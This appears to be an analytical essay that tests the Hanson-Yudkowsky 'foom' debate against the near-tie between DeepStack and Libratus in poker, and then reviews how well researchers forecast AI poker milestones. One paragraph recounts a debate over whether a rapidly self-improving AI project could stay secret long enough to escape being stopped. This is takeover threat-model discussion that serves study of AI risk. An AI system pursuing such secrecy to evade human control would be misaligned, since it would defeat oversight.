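Poker should count for Hanson, at least on the question of leads, by the standard Yudkowsky applied to Go. If one laboratory's lead in Go is evidence that laboratories can pull ahead, then two universities' near tie in poker is evidence that they often don't. Poker does resemble Go in its speed of progress. Yudkowsky stressed that Go programs went from no threat to professionals to far beyond them in about two years, and Carnegie Mellon went from a clear loss with Claudico to a clear win with Libratus in 20 months. So progress can be very fast without being concentrated in one place, and evidence of speed shouldn't be treated as evidence of a large lead.

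### What they should have expected from poker

In 2008 Hanson listed factors that make the best competitor's lead larger or smaller. Yudkowsky agreed with all of them and proposed more, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own progress. The table applies some of these factors to two-player no-limit poker.

| Factor | Effect on the lead | Poker in 2016 |
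|---|---|---|
| Competitors learn about each other's work | Smaller | Both groups published their main algorithms |
| Shared standards | Smaller | One yearly competition, with one version of the game |
| Few competitors | Larger | Two leading groups, after the Prague researchers joined Alberta |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Larger | Solving the rest of the hand during play made a big difference |
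| Unequal resources | Larger | Carnegie Mellon had most of a supercomputer |
| Past wins make new ones easier | Larger | Carnegie Mellon could build on its earlier programs |
| Recursivity | Larger | None, because poker programs can't do research |

Some of Hanson's factors suggest a large gap between projects and others a small one, and he didn't say how much weight each should have. Someone using his list could have explained a gap of five years as easily as a gap of weeks. In hindsight, publication seems to have outweighed Carnegie Mellon's advantage in computing, but the list doesn't imply that it would.

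Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about recursivity. Yudkowsky thought it explained why human brains came to dominate the planet while Engelbart's tools did not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea, and saw no reason why AI systems would build on their own successes more than human teams with good tools do.

Libratus's self-improver improved its strategy but not the algorithms or the people who wrote them, so it was not recursive. The bet sizes it added one night did not help it add more the next. In 2008, Yudkowsky had already set aside the chess computer Deep Blue as a program that beat humans in an "inhuman, specialized way", and DeepStack and Libratus belong in the same class.

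#### Large insights and shared ideas

Poker is a better test of Yudkowsky and Hanson's smaller disagreements, and it partly supports each of them. Solving the rest of a hand during play gave Libratus its clear win over Baby Tartanian8, and it was the kind of large insight Yudkowsky had in mind. But the details mattered too, as Hanson would expect. Halving the number of CFR rounds was enough to make one copy of DeepStack lose to Slumbot.

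In poker, a large insight did not produce a large lead, because most of what was needed to reach it was already public. This weakens any argument that one project will pull ahead just because progress depends on a few insights. The argument works only if the insights also stay private or are too hard for others to use.

The two teams shared very little apart from ideas. Each trained or computed its own program, and neither gave the other a network or a blueprint strategy. This fits Yudkowsky's description of a field in which a few algorithms spread and everything else stays local. It fits less well with Hanson's emphasis on a common stock of accumulated content. But the teams still finished close together, so published ideas can be enough to let a rival keep up.

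### A gap in time and a gap in strength

The poker dates show how far apart two teams were in time, but anyone worried about one project dominating the others needs to know how much stronger one team was than the other.

A program can beat professionals narrowly or by a wide margin. DeepStack and Libratus also faced opponents of different quality, so the two programs could have differed considerably in skill even though they won at almost the same time.

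How far ahead a head start puts a team depends on the rate of progress. Carnegie Mellon's results against specialists improved by nearly 240 mbb per hand between the start of Claudico's match and the start of Libratus's, or about 12 a month. At that rate, the 65 days between DeepStack's first hand and Libratus's would be worth about 25 mbb, half of what professionals consider a sizable edge. This estimate is rough because the human teams differed and progress was uneven. For example, subgame solving improved results against Baby Tartanian8 by about 70 mbb all at once, so a team that got it working one day before its rival would have been that far ahead for a day.

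The same calculation shows why Yudkowsky could accept the poker dates without changing his mind. Suppose two AI projects follow the same path 65 days apart. If their abilities, by some agreed measure, double every year, the leader is about 13 percent ahead. If they double every week, the leader is more than 600 times as capable. A gap of weeks matters little when progress is slow but could be decisive if AI systems were rapidly speeding up their own development.

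Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold without weekly doubling, even if the process took two years. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but had happened before. The poker case doesn't help settle this disagreement, because nobody had a reason to stop a rival's poker program.

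### How far the case should move a reader

Evidence favours one view over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that view than under the other. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that Hanson and Yudkowsky are equally likely to be right. If a close finish in poker had a 60 percent chance under Hanson's view and a 50 percent chance under Yudkowsky's, the reader should now give Hanson's view a probability of 60/(60 + 50), or about 55 percent. The 60 and 50 percent figures are invented, but a much larger difference between them would be hard to defend, because both men accepted that open publication keeps competitors close and neither expected a poker program to improve itself.

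Poker is stronger evidence against the simpler claim that a laboratory with better hardware or rare expertise will usually pull far ahead, even without self-improving AI. Carnegie Mellon had a supercomputer but did not reach superhuman poker before Alberta.

Even there, the choice of example matters. Poker had four main milestones, two in the fixed-bet game and two in no-limit, and only two-player no-limit had a close second. Pluribus alone would be equally weak evidence that one team can stay ahead for years, because it had so little competition.

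Pluribus does show a milder form of cumulative advantage, since, as Fortune points out, it built on Libratus's techniques. This kind of advantage occurs in many fields, and it gave Brown and Sandholm nothing like the runaway growth that Yudkowsky described.

Poker research was also small and open, and its results earned little money. Companies competing over valuable AI systems have stronger reasons to keep their methods secret, which would remove the main reason the poker teams stayed close to each other. But these companies also tend to have more competitors and more staff moving between them, which would make it harder for one to pull far ahead. It is also unclear how much a game can reveal about wider abilities. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, said in Scientific American's *Time to Fold, Humans* that DeepStack's approach seemed quite general, but that poker is still much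 simpler than the real world, where conditions keep changing and goals are not always clear.

Deciding between Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views requires evidence from projects in which AI systems do much of the research. If such a project gained a small lead and its rivals stayed close for years, that would count against Yudkowsky's view far more than the poker case does.

### Did anyone see it coming?

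Another way to judge how surprising these results were is to compare them with earlier forecasts. In May and June 2016, a few months before DeepStack's matches, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, putting each one to a random group of at least 24 people. The poker milestone was playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker.

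In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues later checked the answers and calculated that the researchers had given a 50 percent chance of success by the middle of 2021. The method in the 2016 survey puts the date at early 2020. Both methods fit a curve to each person's answers to show how the probability rises over time. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, while Zhang and colleagues took the median of the curves' parameters, which reduces the effect of extreme answers.

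Zhang and colleagues counted Pluribus as the achievement. The table also shows how the forecast would look if the two-player wins counted.

| Event | Time after the survey | Ahead of early 2020 | Ahead of mid-2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack finishes its matches, December 2016 | 6 months | 3 years | 4½ years |
| Libratus wins, January 2017 | 8 months | 3 years | 4½ years |
| *Science* publishes Pluribus, July 2019 | 3 years | 7 months | 2 years |

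If Pluribus is the right test, the forecast was quite good. An event given a 50 percent chance of happening by a certain date should happen before that date about half of the time, so an error of seven months or even two years doesn't make the forecast a bad one. If the two-player wins are the right test, the researchers failed to predict something that was only months away.

The milestone's wording gives no reason to prefer either test. The main event of the World Series is a large tournament in which forced bets rise and players' stacks change from hand to hand. None of the three programs played under those conditions, so on a strict reading the milestone had still not been reached in 2019. On a loose reading, "well enough to win" is a low standard, because a tournament involves so much luck that many players who are not the best in the world could win.

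The researchers also had to estimate when the milestone would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-equipped laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. If Pluribus was the achievement, the milestone was probably feasible by the middle of 2018, before any public demonstration, which adds about a year to the forecast's error. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that a 2023 survey asked about all the 2016 tasks again, including any that its organizers thought AI had already achieved, so researchers were still giving dates for poker four years after Pluribus.

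The early poker result does not show that AI researchers were too cautious in general. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the researchers' 2016 forecasts implied AI would reach about four milestones by the start of 2022, but they counted two, poker and an Atari benchmark. A DeepMind program passed the Atari benchmark in 2020, more than 13 years before the date by which the researchers had given it a 50 percent chance. The researchers had expected AI to beat the best human Angry Birds players before it won at poker, but it had not done so by the time of the count.

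#### Forecasts by people close to the work

Individual forecasts did worse. Sandholm once believed that no computer would beat the best players in his lifetime, and his own program proved him wrong, though he had formed that belief before CFR was published. By January 2017 he gave Libratus an even chance of winning, while betting sites' odds implied a 17 to 20 percent chance. Libratus won, so his estimate was closer, but a single match can't show which forecast was more reasonable.

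Go had surprised people in the same way. Nautilus reports that computers mastered the game about ten years before many researchers expected. Yudkowsky admits that he would not have predicted AlphaGo either and lost money betting against the speed of its progress, even though he expected AI to advance quickly.

Progress in six-player poker then surprised some people who had just seen programs win at the two-player game. Soon after Libratus's win, Financial Advisor wrote that there was "no clear path" from DeepStack and Libratus to a program that could confidently beat a group of people. The article was right that equilibrium strategies lose their guarantee at larger tables, but it also described winning there as a matter of exploiting other players' weaknesses. Less than two and a half years later, Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker without studying its opponents.
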